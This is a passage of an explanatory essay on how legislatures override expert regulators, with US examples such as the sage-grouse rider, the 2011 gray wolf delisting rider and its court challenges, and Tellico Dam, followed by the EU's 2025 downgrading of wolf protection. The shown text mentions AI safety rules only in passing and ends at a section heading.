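# Legislative Override of Expert Regulatory Decisions, and What It Means for Binding AI Safety Rules

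## How a legislature can undo an expert regulator's decision

Legislatures in most modern states leave technical decisions to specialist agencies, which lawyers call delegation. A statute sets a goal, such as clean drinking water or the survival of native wildlife, and an agency works out which chemicals or species need attention and how much. An expert determination is a decision that a statute assigns to an agency and that rests at least partly on scientific or technical evidence. In US law it is usually either a rule, which sets general requirements for the future, or an order, which decides one matter, such as a licence.

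A legislature that delegates a decision to an expert regulator can also take it back. A legislative override is a statute, or a resolution with the force of a statute, that cancels, narrows, delays or replaces an expert determination. The US Congress has overridden agencies on wildlife, car safety, workplace injuries and food additives, and lawmakers in Washington and Brussels now face the same question of how to divide decisions between legislators and experts over binding safety rules for AI models. Critics tend to see overrides as politicians voting down science, while defenders see them as elected people correcting unelected officials. Which description fits depends a good deal on what the legislature disagreed with and how it overrode the decision.

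### Why legislatures delegate, and why the statute wins

The most obvious reason for Congress to delegate is capacity. It has 535 members and at most a few thousand staff, while the agencies have more than two million people, as Bull notes in *The Once and Future Legislature* (2025). Bull does not think this excuses vague laws. He read the statutes behind the major regulations of 2014 and 2018 and judged that Congress had given at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. The coding is his own, and his publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, litigates against broad agency powers. He accepts, though, that Congress almost never sets a number that requires technical fact-finding, such as a ceiling of 15 micrograms of lead per litre of water. He also describes a less respectable motive for delegating, which is that a member who votes for safe water and leaves the details to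 an agency can claim credit for solving the problem without having to say how.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law to describe two gaps between a legislature and an agency it creates. The agency knows more than the legislature, which is often why the legislature created it. The agency's aims may also drift from those in its statute, because of capture by the industry it regulates or pressures inside the organisation. Courts handle both gaps mainly through procedure. A judge who cannot tell whether a number is right can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons.

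Garvey and Stiff's *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2023), written for the Congressional Research Service, starts from a Supreme Court remark that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. The Constitution requires only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. Congress can withdraw the agency's power by passing another statute, and the newer law prevails over whatever the agency did under the older one.

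Congress also faces fewer legal requirements than an agency does when it undoes a rule. An agency that wants to repeal its own rule must generally publish a proposal, invite comments and explain the result, as it did when it issued the rule. Congress can act without holding a hearing, gathering evidence or explaining its decision, and courts do not ordinarily strike down a statute because the science behind it was poor.

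### Findings and policy choices

Suppose biologists model a population of birds and estimate a 4 percent chance that it dies out within fifty years. The estimate is a scientific finding, but whether 4 percent is low enough to leave the birds without legal protection is a policy choice. A law that protects every population with a risk above 1 percent covers these birds, and a law with a 5 percent threshold does not, although both rest on the same estimate. If a country has ten such populations, each with an independent 4 percent risk, and protects none of them, the chance of losing at least one within fifty years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to accept that risk in exchange for cheaper energy.

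A legislature can sensibly dispute the cut-off, because voters elect it to decide how much risk the country should bear and who should pay to reduce it. It has no comparable standing on the 4 percent estimate, because a vote cannot make an estimate more accurate. Legislators who doubt the estimate can commission another study or ask outside scientists to check the model, but the case for changing it then rests on the new evidence. They may have trouble getting that evidence. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* (Richardson, 2019) observes that Congress can turn to its own research offices or to universities and companies, but in practice relies heavily on information from the executive branch. The agency whose finding is in dispute will often hold the best data.

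The line between fact and policy is less clear in practice. Suppose the biologists' plausible range runs from 1 to 12 percent because they disagree about future droughts. Somebody must decide whether to act on the middle of the range or the cautious end, and no observation available today will settle it. Dudley (2025), in *Prepared Statement of Susan E. Dudley*, told a Senate subcommittee that many regulatory questions fall between fact and policy. For example, whether a chemical harms animals in controlled experiments is a question of fact, and what restrictions to impose is a question of policy, but how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people is somewhere between the two. The physicist Alvin Weinberg named such questions "trans-science" in 1972. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, also cites a warning from the legal scholar Wendy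 Wagner about the "science charade", the habit of presenting policy choices as if they followed from the data.

This complicates the charge that an override is anti-scientific. If an agency has buried a choice about how cautious to be inside its risk estimate, a legislature that rejects the estimate may really be rejecting that choice. But a legislature that dislikes the consequences of a scientific finding can also call the finding a value judgement. Legislatures rarely specify in the statute whether they dispute the science or the choice about caution, though an honest override would.

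### The votes and the five routes

An ordinary bill needs a simple majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature. Senate rules, however, give a simple majority no motion to end debate and pass a bill, so opponents can hold it up indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster. To limit debate, sixteen senators must file a cloture motion, and three fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Most bills face two possible filibusters, one on the motion to take the bill up and another on the bill itself. If the president vetoes the bill, overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes.

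| Route | What Congress does | Votes needed in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific statute | Writes its own answer to one decision into law | 60 to end debate, then a simple majority |
| Rider | Attaches the answer to a bill on another subject, usually spending | 60 to end debate on the whole bill, then a simple majority |
| Fast disapproval | Cancels a rule by joint resolution | Simple majority |
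| Change of mandate, threshold or money | Alters what the agency may do, whom it covers or what it can spend | 60 to end debate, then a simple majority; a simple majority alone for budget changes that qualify for the special "reconciliation" procedure |
| Preemption | Displaces the rules of a lower government | 60 to end debate, then a simple majority |

The House needs a simple majority on every route, and the president can veto every one of them.

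Overriding a decision by specific statute exposes members of Congress the most politically, since they must vote on the override itself and defend it at home. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes an override easier by letting Congress cancel an agency rule through a resolution that opponents in the Senate cannot filibuster. Some other statutes require an agency to report a proposed action and wait, as with the choice of a nuclear waste repository, so that Congress has time to legislate against it. Congress can also provide that a proposal takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. The default matters as much as the vote count because a divided Congress mostly does nothing, which leaves an agency's decision in place under a disapproval procedure but blocks it under an approval procedure.

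Congress can also leave existing determinations alone and change the conditions under which the agency makes the next one, as in the permitting bill it sent to the president on 1 December 2026. On 9 November, 73 senators voted to advance the bill, more than the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The final Senate vote was 62 to 33, according to the Associated Press's *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026). The bill amends the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and the main environmental review statute, narrows court challenges and sets deadlines for agency reviews. A biologist with a deadline will collect less evidence than one without. The bill does not reverse any particular finding about a river or a species, but environmental groups expect it to weaken protection.

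A legislature can similarly raise a threshold, the number in a law that determines who is covered, such as a bank's total assets or the computing power behind an AI model. Raising it releases companies from supervision without anyone having to argue that they are safe. Finally, Congress can preempt state law, either by replacing it with a federal standard or by forbidding it without a replacement. The two are much the same for the state regulator, whose determination no longer applies in either case.

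### The sage-grouse rider

Riders work because they are attached to spending bills that Congress must pass. A member who objects to a rider has to weigh it against the funding of whole departments, and so does a president considering a veto. Congress has broad power to put conditions on money, and it can forbid an agency to spend anything on a task that another statute permits or even requires.

The greater sage-grouse, a ground bird found in eleven western states, has declined by 80 percent since 1965, and Congress has barred federal protection for it in spending bills since 2014, according to Utah Public Radio's *Budget bill blocks endangered species protection for sage grouse* (2022). The current ban, section 119 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026), prohibits the Interior Department from using funds in "this or any other Act" to write or issue a proposed rule for the bird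 under section 4 of the Endangered Species Act, which governs listing. The department must propose a rule and take public comment before it can issue a final one, so the ban stops the whole listing process.

In September 2015 the Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency responsible, concluded that the grouse did not need listing. That year the Obama administration had brokered a conservation compromise among states, ranchers, tribes, environmental groups and the oil industry, which the first Trump administration then weakened. The rider has kept the agency from turning a different conclusion into law since circumstances changed. It did not cancel an existing decision to protect the bird, and it does not claim that the bird is safe. The 80 percent decline does not show by itself that the agency would have decided to list the grouse, since a species can lose 80 percent of its numbers and still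 be far from extinction. In 2022 Robert Dewey of Defenders of Wildlife asked Congress to let biologists make that judgement. A first draft of that year's bill had dropped the ban, but the final version restored it.

The sage-grouse ban was still in force on 5 December 2026. The January act ran only to the end of September, but on 3 September the president signed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December, as The Trucker reported in *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Section 103 of the stopgap keeps the same authorities and conditions on the money as before, according to the staff summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. After 11 December the ban lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Western Caucus' *Prohibition of ESA Funding for the Greater Sage-Grouse* provides wording for House members to request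 for fiscal 2027, and section 116 of the House's draft Interior bill would continue the ban, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Oppose Anti ESA riders in FY27 Interior Approps*. Late in November neither chamber's full-year bill was close to becoming law. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate none, and that a leading Senate Democrat wanted another stopgap into January, when her party takes control of both houses. A stopgap with the usual terms would extend the ban.

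A rider's passage is weak evidence that members support it, because they vote on the whole bill. The January act funded several departments at once. The Senate voted 80 to 13 to take it up, 85 to 14 to end debate and 82 to 15 to pass it, and the House passed it 397 to 28, according to LegiList's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*. Bargaining over the text decides which riders get that far, and most do not. The same act left out dozens of other wildlife provisions from a House bill, according to the Endangered Species Coalition's *Congress Passes Funding Bill for the Department of Interior* (2026). Other riders have gone much further than a yearly ban on one document, such as the one that removed gray wolves from the protected list.

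### What an ordinary legislature cannot do

Congress once had a tool that was easier to use than any of the five. Many statutes gave the executive a power but let one house, or both houses without the president, veto particular uses of it. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned an immigration law that let either house cancel the Attorney General's decision in a deportation case by simple resolution. The Supreme Court held that any legislative action that changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislative branch must pass both houses and go to the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court added that once Congress has enacted a law, it can control the law's execution only indirectly, by passing new legislation. Committees can still hold hearings and demand documents, and either house can pass a resolution condemning an official, but the resolution is not legally binding.

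The president's position often decides whether an expert agency's decision survives. If the president supports the decision, Congress can undo it only if two thirds of both houses oppose it. If the president no longer supports it, 41 senators can still block an ordinary bill, but they cannot block a fast disapproval resolution. Congress may also defund a rule, but it may not use its spending power to punish the people who wrote it. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Court struck down a provision that barred the payment of salaries to named individuals because it punished them without a trial.

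An ordinary legislature cannot bind its successors. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810, with an exception for rights that people had already acquired under the old law. A later Congress can therefore repeal a statute even if it contains an entrenchment clause, which forbids repeal or requires a special majority for it. This means Congress cannot use a statute to make either an agency's independence or an override of its decisions permanent. The permitting bill of 2026, for example, would limit how far later administrations may revoke permits, but a later Congress could remove those limits.

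The difficulty of passing new statutes protects old ones. Bull points out that if Congress gave the president sweeping powers, taking them back would require the president's own signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The 60-vote hurdle adds protection, but it is a Senate rule with no basis in the Constitution. The threshold was two thirds until the 1970s (Michigan Public, 2026), and in 2026 Senator Mike Lee and others campaigned to make filibustering senators hold the floor and talk.

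### Presidents and courts

Presidents and judges also undo expert decisions, and news reports often fail to distinguish these actions from a legislature's. A president works through the agency by choosing its leaders, dismissing them where the law allows, and directing it to reconsider. The agency must then repeal the rule by the same public procedure that produced it, and a court can review its reasons. The next president can use the same method to reverse the change.

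A court reviews whether the agency stayed within its statute and reasoned properly. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), when the Supreme Court ended a forty-year practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, judges have decided for themselves what a statute allows. Dudley cites a survey which found that lower courts invalidated new rules almost 84 percent of the time in the first six months after the decision, though rules challenged in court are not a representative sample. She expects judges to keep deferring to agencies on technical facts and policy judgement. An agency that loses on its reasoning can usually try again with better reasons, and if it loses on the meaning of the statute, Congress can amend the statute. But if an act of Congress removes the agency's authority, the agency cannot try again until a later Congress restores it.

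## Gray wolves in the United States and Europe

The Endangered Species Act of 1973, the main US law against extinction, separates science from cost more sharply than most statutes do. Section 4, codified as *Determination of endangered species and threatened species*, requires the Secretary of the Interior to decide whether a species is endangered or threatened "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". Commercial data means information about trade in the species. Congress added the word "solely" in 1982 to make plain that the Secretary may not consider the cost of protection. When adding a species to the list or removing one, the Secretary, acting through the Fish and Wildlife Service, considers habitat loss, overuse, disease or predation, weak legal protection, and anything else that threatens survival. The Secretary considers cost only when mapping the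 species' critical habitat, and may then leave out areas that would be expensive to protect unless doing so would cause extinction.

In 2011 Congress set this procedure aside for wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains and ordered the Service to remove most of them from the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Gray Wolves Under the Endangered Species Act (ESA)* calls this an "unusual step". Bills before Congress in 2026 would do the same for wolves in most of the country.

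### Recovery, and the delisting rule of 2009

Hunting and a government eradication campaign eliminated wolves from Montana, Idaho and Wyoming by the 1930s. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service listed the northern Rocky Mountain wolf as endangered in 1974. In 1987 it set a recovery goal of at least ten breeding pairs and 100 wolves in each of three areas (northwestern Montana, central Idaho and greater Yellowstone) for three consecutive years. A 1994 review judged that about 300 wolves in 30 pairs, with some breeding between the areas, would probably persist for a long time, but called the goal minimal. The Service released Canadian wolves into Idaho and Yellowstone in 1995 and 1996, and the population first reached the goal in 2000.

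The Service could not delist the wolf on population numbers alone. It also had to consider what law would protect the animal once federal protection ended. It approved the management plans of Montana and Idaho in 2004 but rejected Wyoming's. It accepted a revised Wyoming plan in 2007 and delisted the whole population in February 2008. Twelve groups sued, and that July Judge Donald Molloy of the federal district court in Montana suspended the rule. He thought the Service had probably acted arbitrarily on two points. It had no evidence that wolves from the three areas were interbreeding, and Wyoming had not committed to keeping 15 breeding pairs. The Service asked him to cancel the rule and started again.

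The second attempt was the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Final Rule To Identify the Northern Rocky Mountain Population of Gray Wolf* (2009), published on 2 April. The Service put the population at 1,639 wolves, including 95 breeding pairs, which was more than five times the goal for wolves and three times the goal for pairs. It also reported new data showing genetic exchange between the areas. This time it judged Wyoming's law inadequate, so it kept federal protection there and ended it in Montana, Idaho and parts of Washington, Oregon and Utah.

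The rule ran into legal trouble because it split the population. The act allows the Service to treat a "distinct population segment", a group of animals that is separate from the rest of its species and significant to it, as if it were a species. The Service had defined the northern Rockies wolves as one such segment but protected only part of it. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Salazar*, decided on 5 August 2010 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, Molloy held that the act does not allow this, and that if a population is endangered in a significant portion of its range, the Service must list all of it. He accepted that the rule might be a "pragmatic solution to a difficult biological issue" but found it unlawful.

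Molloy decided the case on the first of the lead plaintiffs' nine claims and did not rule on the others, several of which were scientific. The plaintiffs had argued that the recovery targets were out of date, that the three areas were still too isolated from one another, and that the Service had ignored the loss of the wolf's historic range. Molloy also observed that the acceptable level of extinction risk is an ethical and policy judgement, so science alone cannot settle when a species has recovered. In October the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2010) restored the protections to comply with his ruling. The federal government, Idaho and Montana appealed.

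### Section 1713

Congress intervened before the appeal was heard. In April 2011, under threat of a government shutdown, it was settling a late budget for the rest of the fiscal year. Representative Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, and Senator Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat facing re-election, secured a two-sentence provision in the bill, section 1713. The House passed the bill 260 to 167 and the Senate 81 to 19, and President Obama signed it on 15 April. Among the five routes of override, section 1713 was a specific statute passed as a rider.

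The provision's first sentence gave the Secretary 60 days to reissue the 2009 rule "without regard to any other provision of statute or regulation that applies". The second barred judicial review of the reissue and left in place a separate Wyoming judgment about that state's management plan. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service complied on 5 May by publishing *Reissuance of Final Rule To Identify the Northern Rocky Mountain Population* (2011). It took no public comments and made no new assessment of the wolves. The regulatory text differed from the 2009 version only by omitting a separate delisting of Great Lakes wolves, which the Service had since withdrawn under a legal settlement.

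Members of Congress hardly discussed the provision in public. When Molloy looked for evidence of their intent, he found that only one legislator had commented on the provision during the debates, and that legislator opposed it.

### Klein, Robertson and the Ninth Circuit

Environmental groups sued on the day of the reissue, claiming that Congress had violated the separation of powers. Congress makes law and courts decide cases under it, they said, so Congress may not decide a pending case itself. They did not argue that Congress lacked power over wolves.

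The precedent they relied on, *United States v. Klein*, arose from a Civil War statute that let owners of seized property recover the proceeds if they had been loyal to the Union. The Supreme Court had held that a presidential pardon proved loyalty, and the claimant in *Klein* won on that basis in the lower court. While the government's appeal was pending, Congress attached a rider to a spending bill. The rider said that accepting a pardon generally proved disloyalty, and it required courts to dismiss any case won because of a pardon. The Supreme Court struck the rider down in 1872. Congress had left the loyalty requirement unchanged but told judges what the evidence should prove.

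*Klein* had to be consistent with an earlier case. In the 1850s the Court ruled that a bridge at Wheeling unlawfully obstructed river traffic, and Congress responded by declaring the bridge a lawful mail route. The Court accepted this because, even if the bridge still obstructed boats, the law no longer prohibited that. So Congress may change the law that governs a pending case, even if one side then loses, but it may not dictate the result without changing the law.

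*Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992) made it much easier for Congress to stay within that limit. Environmental groups had won an injunction against logging in forests inhabited by the northern spotted owl. Congress then passed a rider that set new rules for logging there. Under the rider, complying with those rules would satisfy the statutes at issue in the lawsuits, which it listed by name and docket number. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held the provision unconstitutional under *Klein*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that the provision had "compelled changes in law, not findings or results under old law". The agencies could now comply with either the old statutes or the new rules.

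Section 1713 could be read as amending the Endangered Species Act for one rule, or as leaving the act unchanged and ordering the Secretary to enforce a rule that a court had found to violate it. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies et al v. Salazar et al* (2011), Judge Molloy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana wrote that he would have struck the section down under *Klein* if he had been free to. But Ninth Circuit precedent required him to treat a phrase like "without regard to any other provision" as a change in the law, and to choose the reading under which the statute was constitutional.

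The appeals court reached the same outcome with fewer reservations. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Salazar* (14 March 2012), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Congress had amended the law by effectively providing that no other statute, including the Endangered Species Act, applied to the 2009 rule. The plaintiffs argued that this was a repeal, which Congress must make explicit, but the judges replied that the act remained intact. They saw the section's ban on judicial review as further evidence that Congress meant to take the rule out of the ordinary process, so the ban did not count against the section. They refused to read the ban as covering constitutional challenges, and they noted that courts could apparently still review whether the Service followed the 2009 rule's standards for monitoring wolves after delisting.

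Critics reply that this leaves *Klein* with almost nothing to forbid. *Congressional Wolf Delisting and the Erosion of the Separation-of-Powers Doctrine* (Block, 2012) argues that the current approach essentially removes any barrier to meddling in pending cases. Molloy thought that "nonspecific magic words" should not be enough to change the law, and that a valid change should be clear, identify the law it alters, and state the rules for the future. He also noted that the change of law in *Robertson* had preserved the conservation purpose behind the Endangered Species Act. The owl rider replaced the old standards with new ones that a judge could apply to a timber sale, whereas Section 1713 removed the legal test for delisting these wolves without supplying a new one, so a judge had only to check that the rule had been reissued.

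The critics seem right that the remaining test is mostly one of drafting. If Congress has the votes to dictate a result, it nearly always has the votes to add the phrase that makes the result lawful. The Supreme Court later moved further in that direction in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), which upheld a statute written for a single named lawsuit over Iranian assets. Some barriers remain, such as the rule in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that Congress cannot reopen a case after the courts have given a final judgment, but the wolf judgment was still on appeal. It is hard to say what the plaintiffs would have gained from a stricter rule, because Congress could have openly amended the act to let the Service protect part of a population, without constitutional objection. A stricter rule would have forced members to say what they were changing, and perhaps to defend it.

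### What Congress overrode

Section 1713 overrode a legal ruling more than a scientific finding, although people often cite it as the moment when politicians replaced biologists in deciding which species to protect. The Service's staff had concluded that wolves outside Wyoming no longer needed federal protection. Congress set aside a judge's reading of the phrase "distinct population segment" and reinstated the staff's rule in full, including the part that kept wolves in Wyoming protected.

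However, the ban on review also ended the claims that Molloy had not reached, so no court ever tested the recovery targets or the evidence of interbreeding in the 2009 rule. The Service's first delisting had failed in court partly over such evidence less than three years earlier. An agency's finding is more credible when opponents have had a chance to challenge it in court, and Congress gave this one the force of law without that check. Congress's deference to the Service also seems to have depended on what the Service had concluded at the time. Idaho's and Montana's delegations would probably not have deferred to it if it had concluded in 2009 that the wolves still needed protection.

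### Counts and hunting before and after

The later numbers mostly support the Service. The 2008 figures below come from the 2009 rule, and the rest come from joint annual reports by the Service and the states. All are minimum year-end counts as first published, and later reports revised some.

| Year | Montana | Idaho | Both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 491 | 846 | 1,337 |
| 2010 | 566 | 705 | 1,271 |
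| 2011 | 653 | 746 | 1,399 |
| 2012 | 625 | 683 | 1,308 |
| 2015 | 536 | 786 | 1,322 |

Montana and Idaho had held their first public hunts in the autumn of 2009, after Molloy declined to stop them because the quotas were small. Hunters killed 72 wolves in Montana and about 185 in Idaho. There was no hunt in 2010, when the wolves were back on the list. In 2011–12, the first season after the rider, hunters killed 166 wolves in Montana, and hunters and trappers killed 379 in Idaho, roughly doubling the combined toll. The two states' wolf population fell by about 7 percent in 2012 but was slightly higher in 2015 than in 2010. Fast reproduction helps explain this. According to the 2009 rule, a litter averages five pups, four of which usually survive to winter, and a wolf population can more than double in two years when fewer are killed.

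In 2021 both state legislatures went further. Idaho removed the limit on how many wolves one person could kill and allowed year-round trapping on private land. Montana allowed snares, as well as baiting and night hunting on private land. Idaho's population estimate fell from 1,543 wolves in the summer of 2021 to 1,150 two years later. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because Idaho had by then switched to a method based on trail cameras, which gives higher totals than the old counts. In February 2024 the Service estimated that about 2,800 wolves lived in seven western states at the end of 2022, and it rejected petitions to put them back on the list.

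That refusal is also in dispute. Section 1713 settled little of the argument because it barred review only of the 2011 reissue, so a new finding on a new petition can still go to court. In August 2025 Molloy sent the 2024 finding back to the Service to reconsider, without relisting the wolves. Hunting groups appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on 13 October 2026, as Lingenfelter (2026) reported in *At Ninth Circuit, a Fight Over What ‘Recovered’ Means for Montana’s Wolves*. Conservation groups argue that the Service neglected both the areas where wolves used to live and the danger from hunting under weak state rules. Emily Polachek, arguing for the appellants, replied that a species "can't be in danger of extinction in a place that it doesn't occupy". Judge Carlos Bea asked her whether the empty areas were some evidence of decline.

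Fifteen years of data therefore support the claim that wolves in Idaho and Montana would survive without federal protection, at least under the hunting rules the states used. The data cannot show how many wolves there ought to be. Under the 2009 rule, the Service would consider relisting if a state fell below 100 wolves, or stayed below 150 for three years, so either state could kill most of its wolves without meeting either condition. Whether that floor is high enough depends partly on genetics and partly on how much risk people are willing to accept.

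### H.R. 845 and S. 1306

The newer bills follow the 2011 wording on a much larger scale. H.R. 845 and its Senate companion, S. 1306, both called the Pet and Livestock Protection Act, would give the Secretary 60 days to reissue a November 2020 delisting rule and would bar judicial review, according to *Protect gray wolves!*, a Wolf Conservation Center campaign page against the bills. The 2020 rule delisted gray wolves across the lower 48 states, except for the Mexican wolf, which is listed separately. A federal judge in California vacated the rule in February 2022.

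In that ruling, the judge found that the Service had concentrated on the large populations around the Great Lakes and in the northern Rockies and had not properly analysed the threats to the few wolves elsewhere. With the new bills, Congress would again side with the Service against a court, but unlike section 1713, they would reinstate reasoning that a court had found deficient in its use of the evidence.

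The House passed H.R. 845 in December 2025 by 211 votes to 204. On 4 August 2026, Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked the Senate to pass S. 1306 by unanimous consent, but Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected, according to *Senate Dem blocks Republican bill to delist gray wolf* (Stevenson, 2026). A single objection blocks such a request, so the Senate did not vote on the bill. Supporters would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. They could still try to attach it to a spending bill, as Simpson and Tester did.

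Both camps appeal to science. Representative Lauren Boebert, a Colorado Republican who introduced the House bill with Tom Tiffany of Wisconsin, said the evidence that wolves had "fully recovered" had been clear for years, in a statement published by the advocacy group Hunter Nation (2026). The case for recovery is strongest around the Great Lakes. Michigan has more than 750 wolves, Wisconsin around 1,200 and Minnesota nearly 2,500, according to state estimates in KBIA's *Trump plan would allow ranchers to kill wolves* (2026). The federal recovery goal for the region was 100 wolves in Michigan and Wisconsin combined and a stable or growing population in Minnesota. Brian Roell, a large-carnivore specialist at Michigan's wildlife agency, calls the populations in all three states secure.

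Opponents answer that those goals are too low and ignore what wolves do for the land around them by preying on deer and elk. They also argue that counts in three states don't show how wolves are doing in the rest of the country, where there are few or none. Wisconsin gives them some evidence that states may not enforce their own hunting limits. In February 2021, soon after the 2020 rule took effect, the state opened a hunt with a quota of 119 wolves for state-licensed hunters, who killed 218 in under three days. The state's wolf population survived that hunt, and its 2026 estimate was about 1,162, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Wolf Protections on the Clock. What Would Change in Wisconsin?* (2026), a conservative commentary.

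A narrower bill fits the evidence better. Senators Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, both Democrats, propose to delist wolves only in Wisconsin, Minnesota and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Delisting would follow an update to the wolf monitoring plan, and the advisory committee would include tribal representatives. PJ Media reports that their bill went to the same Senate committee as the House bill.

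The claim of recovery is much weaker for the Mexican wolf, a smaller subspecies in Arizona and New Mexico. Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona has introduced a bill to delist it, and he told a House committee in January 2026 that the wolf "has been recovered" and that ranchers were paying for it. KUNM's *Mexican wolf protections are at risk as delisting bills move forward* (2026) gives a count of about 286 animals, so inbred that on average they are as closely related as siblings. The Service's recovery plan sets a minimum average of 320 in the United States over eight years, and conservationists want 750. Gosar's bill would therefore contradict the agency's criteria, whereas section 1713 did not. The House Natural Resources Committee left most of the bill's text unchanged.

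Meanwhile, the administration is pursuing delisting through the ordinary regulatory process. A coalition of industry groups and nonprofits petitioned the Service on 21 August to delist the gray wolf (Cheuk, 2026, *Property rights group petitions FWS to strip protections for gray wolves*). On 4 September President Trump ordered the Interior Department to decide by 3 December whether gray and Mexican wolves meet the federal recovery criteria and, if so, to start removing or reducing their protection. He also asked for recommendations on legislation, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Issues Executive Order in Effort to Strip Protections* (2026). The decision was still pending on 20 November (George-Griffin, 2026, *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list*), and the press had reported no outcome by 5 December. If the department does delist the wolves,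 opponents can sue, as they did successfully in 2008, 2010 and 2022, which is why supporters of the bills want the ban on judicial review as much as the delisting itself.

### Tellico Dam

An earlier fight over the same statute ended with a rider that overruled experts Congress had chosen for the purpose. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam in Tennessee when the Service listed the snail darter, a small fish, as endangered. The reservoir would flood the fish's only known habitat. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the act forbade completing the dam, although the government had spent over $100 million on it. Congress had kept funding the project, but the Court would not treat that funding as an implied exemption. This is one reason later riders state explicitly that other laws do not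 apply.

Congress responded that November by creating the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad". It consists of six senior federal officials and a representative of the affected state. At least five of the seven must agree to exempt a project, and they must find, among other things, that it has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of saving the species. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its economists had concluded that finishing the almost complete dam was not worth the cost.

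Five months later Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added an exemption for the dam to an energy and water spending bill. The House accepted his amendment in less than a minute, without hearing it read. The Senate at first resisted but then gave way, 48 to 44, and President Carter signed the bill that September. Congress had put the question to a specialist body and overrode its clear answer within a year. Unlike the wolf rider, the dam exemption had no agency finding to support it. The committee could not prevent the exemption because Congress had created the committee by ordinary statute and could bypass it with another.

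The snail darter survived, as biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more populations, and the Service took the species off the list in 2022. In 2025 a team led by Thomas Near of Yale reported that the fish was an eastern population of the stargazing darter rather than a separate species. None of this justifies the 1979 vote, because nobody in Congress knew it at the time and the economic case against finishing the dam did not depend on the fish.

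### The European Union lowers the wolf's protection

European legislators took up wolf protection in 2025 more openly, but no more patiently. The EU's 1992 Habitats Directive lists protected species in annexes. Governments must ban the deliberate killing of Annex IV species, with narrow exceptions. They may allow hunting of an Annex V species as long as it stays in, or is moving towards, "favourable conservation status", which means that its population, range and habitat are healthy in the long run. Most EU wolves were in Annex IV.

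In December 2023, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published an analysis estimating that the EU had about 20,300 wolves, up from roughly 11,000 in 2012, and that they killed at least 65,000 livestock a year. The Commission then proposed to lower the wolf's protection status, but first had to change it under the Bern Convention, a wider European wildlife treaty that also protected wolves strictly. EU governments backed the change in September 2024, with Spain and Ireland against, and the treaty's members agreed to it that December. It took effect on 7 March 2025, and the Commission proposed moving the wolf from Annex IV to Annex V the same day.

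The European Parliament approved the proposal on 8 May by 371 votes to 162, with 37 abstentions, using an urgent procedure that skipped the usual committee stage. The Council, which represents the governments, adopted it on 5 June. The directive came into force in July 2025 and gives countries until January 2027 to adapt their laws. Any country may keep strict protection.

Scientists objected to both the evidence and the process. The Large Carnivore Initiative for Europe, a specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, called the Commission's proposal premature and faulty. The governments' own latest assessments had found the wolf's status unfavourable in six of the seven natural regions of the EU where it lives. A single EU-wide total also hides small populations that may be in trouble. Many researchers doubt that general hunting reduces livestock losses much and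 put more trust in fences and guard dogs. The Commission's supporters answered that the strict annex suited an animal close to extinction, and that wolves were now spreading into densely farmed regions.

Critics also questioned the legal route. The Habitats Directive has a procedure for updating Annex IV in light of scientific progress, which requires unanimity in the Council. The Commission instead proposed an ordinary amendment to the directive, which needs a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Spain or Ireland alone could have blocked the change under the first procedure but not the second. This resembles the American shortcut, since a legislature can always avoid a strict procedure for technical updates by amending the law that contains it.

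The EU's version left courts much more to review. Its legislators moved the wolf to a weaker category, Annex V, which has its own legal test, whereas section 1713 had suspended the test altogether. Annex V can still limit hunting. It already covered wolves in part of northern Spain, where the region of Castile and León had authorised hunting them. In July 2024, a year before the EU's change, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a region may not do so while the species' status in the country as a whole is unfavourable, even if wolves are doing well locally.

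## Seat-belt interlocks and saccharin: two overrides from the 1970s

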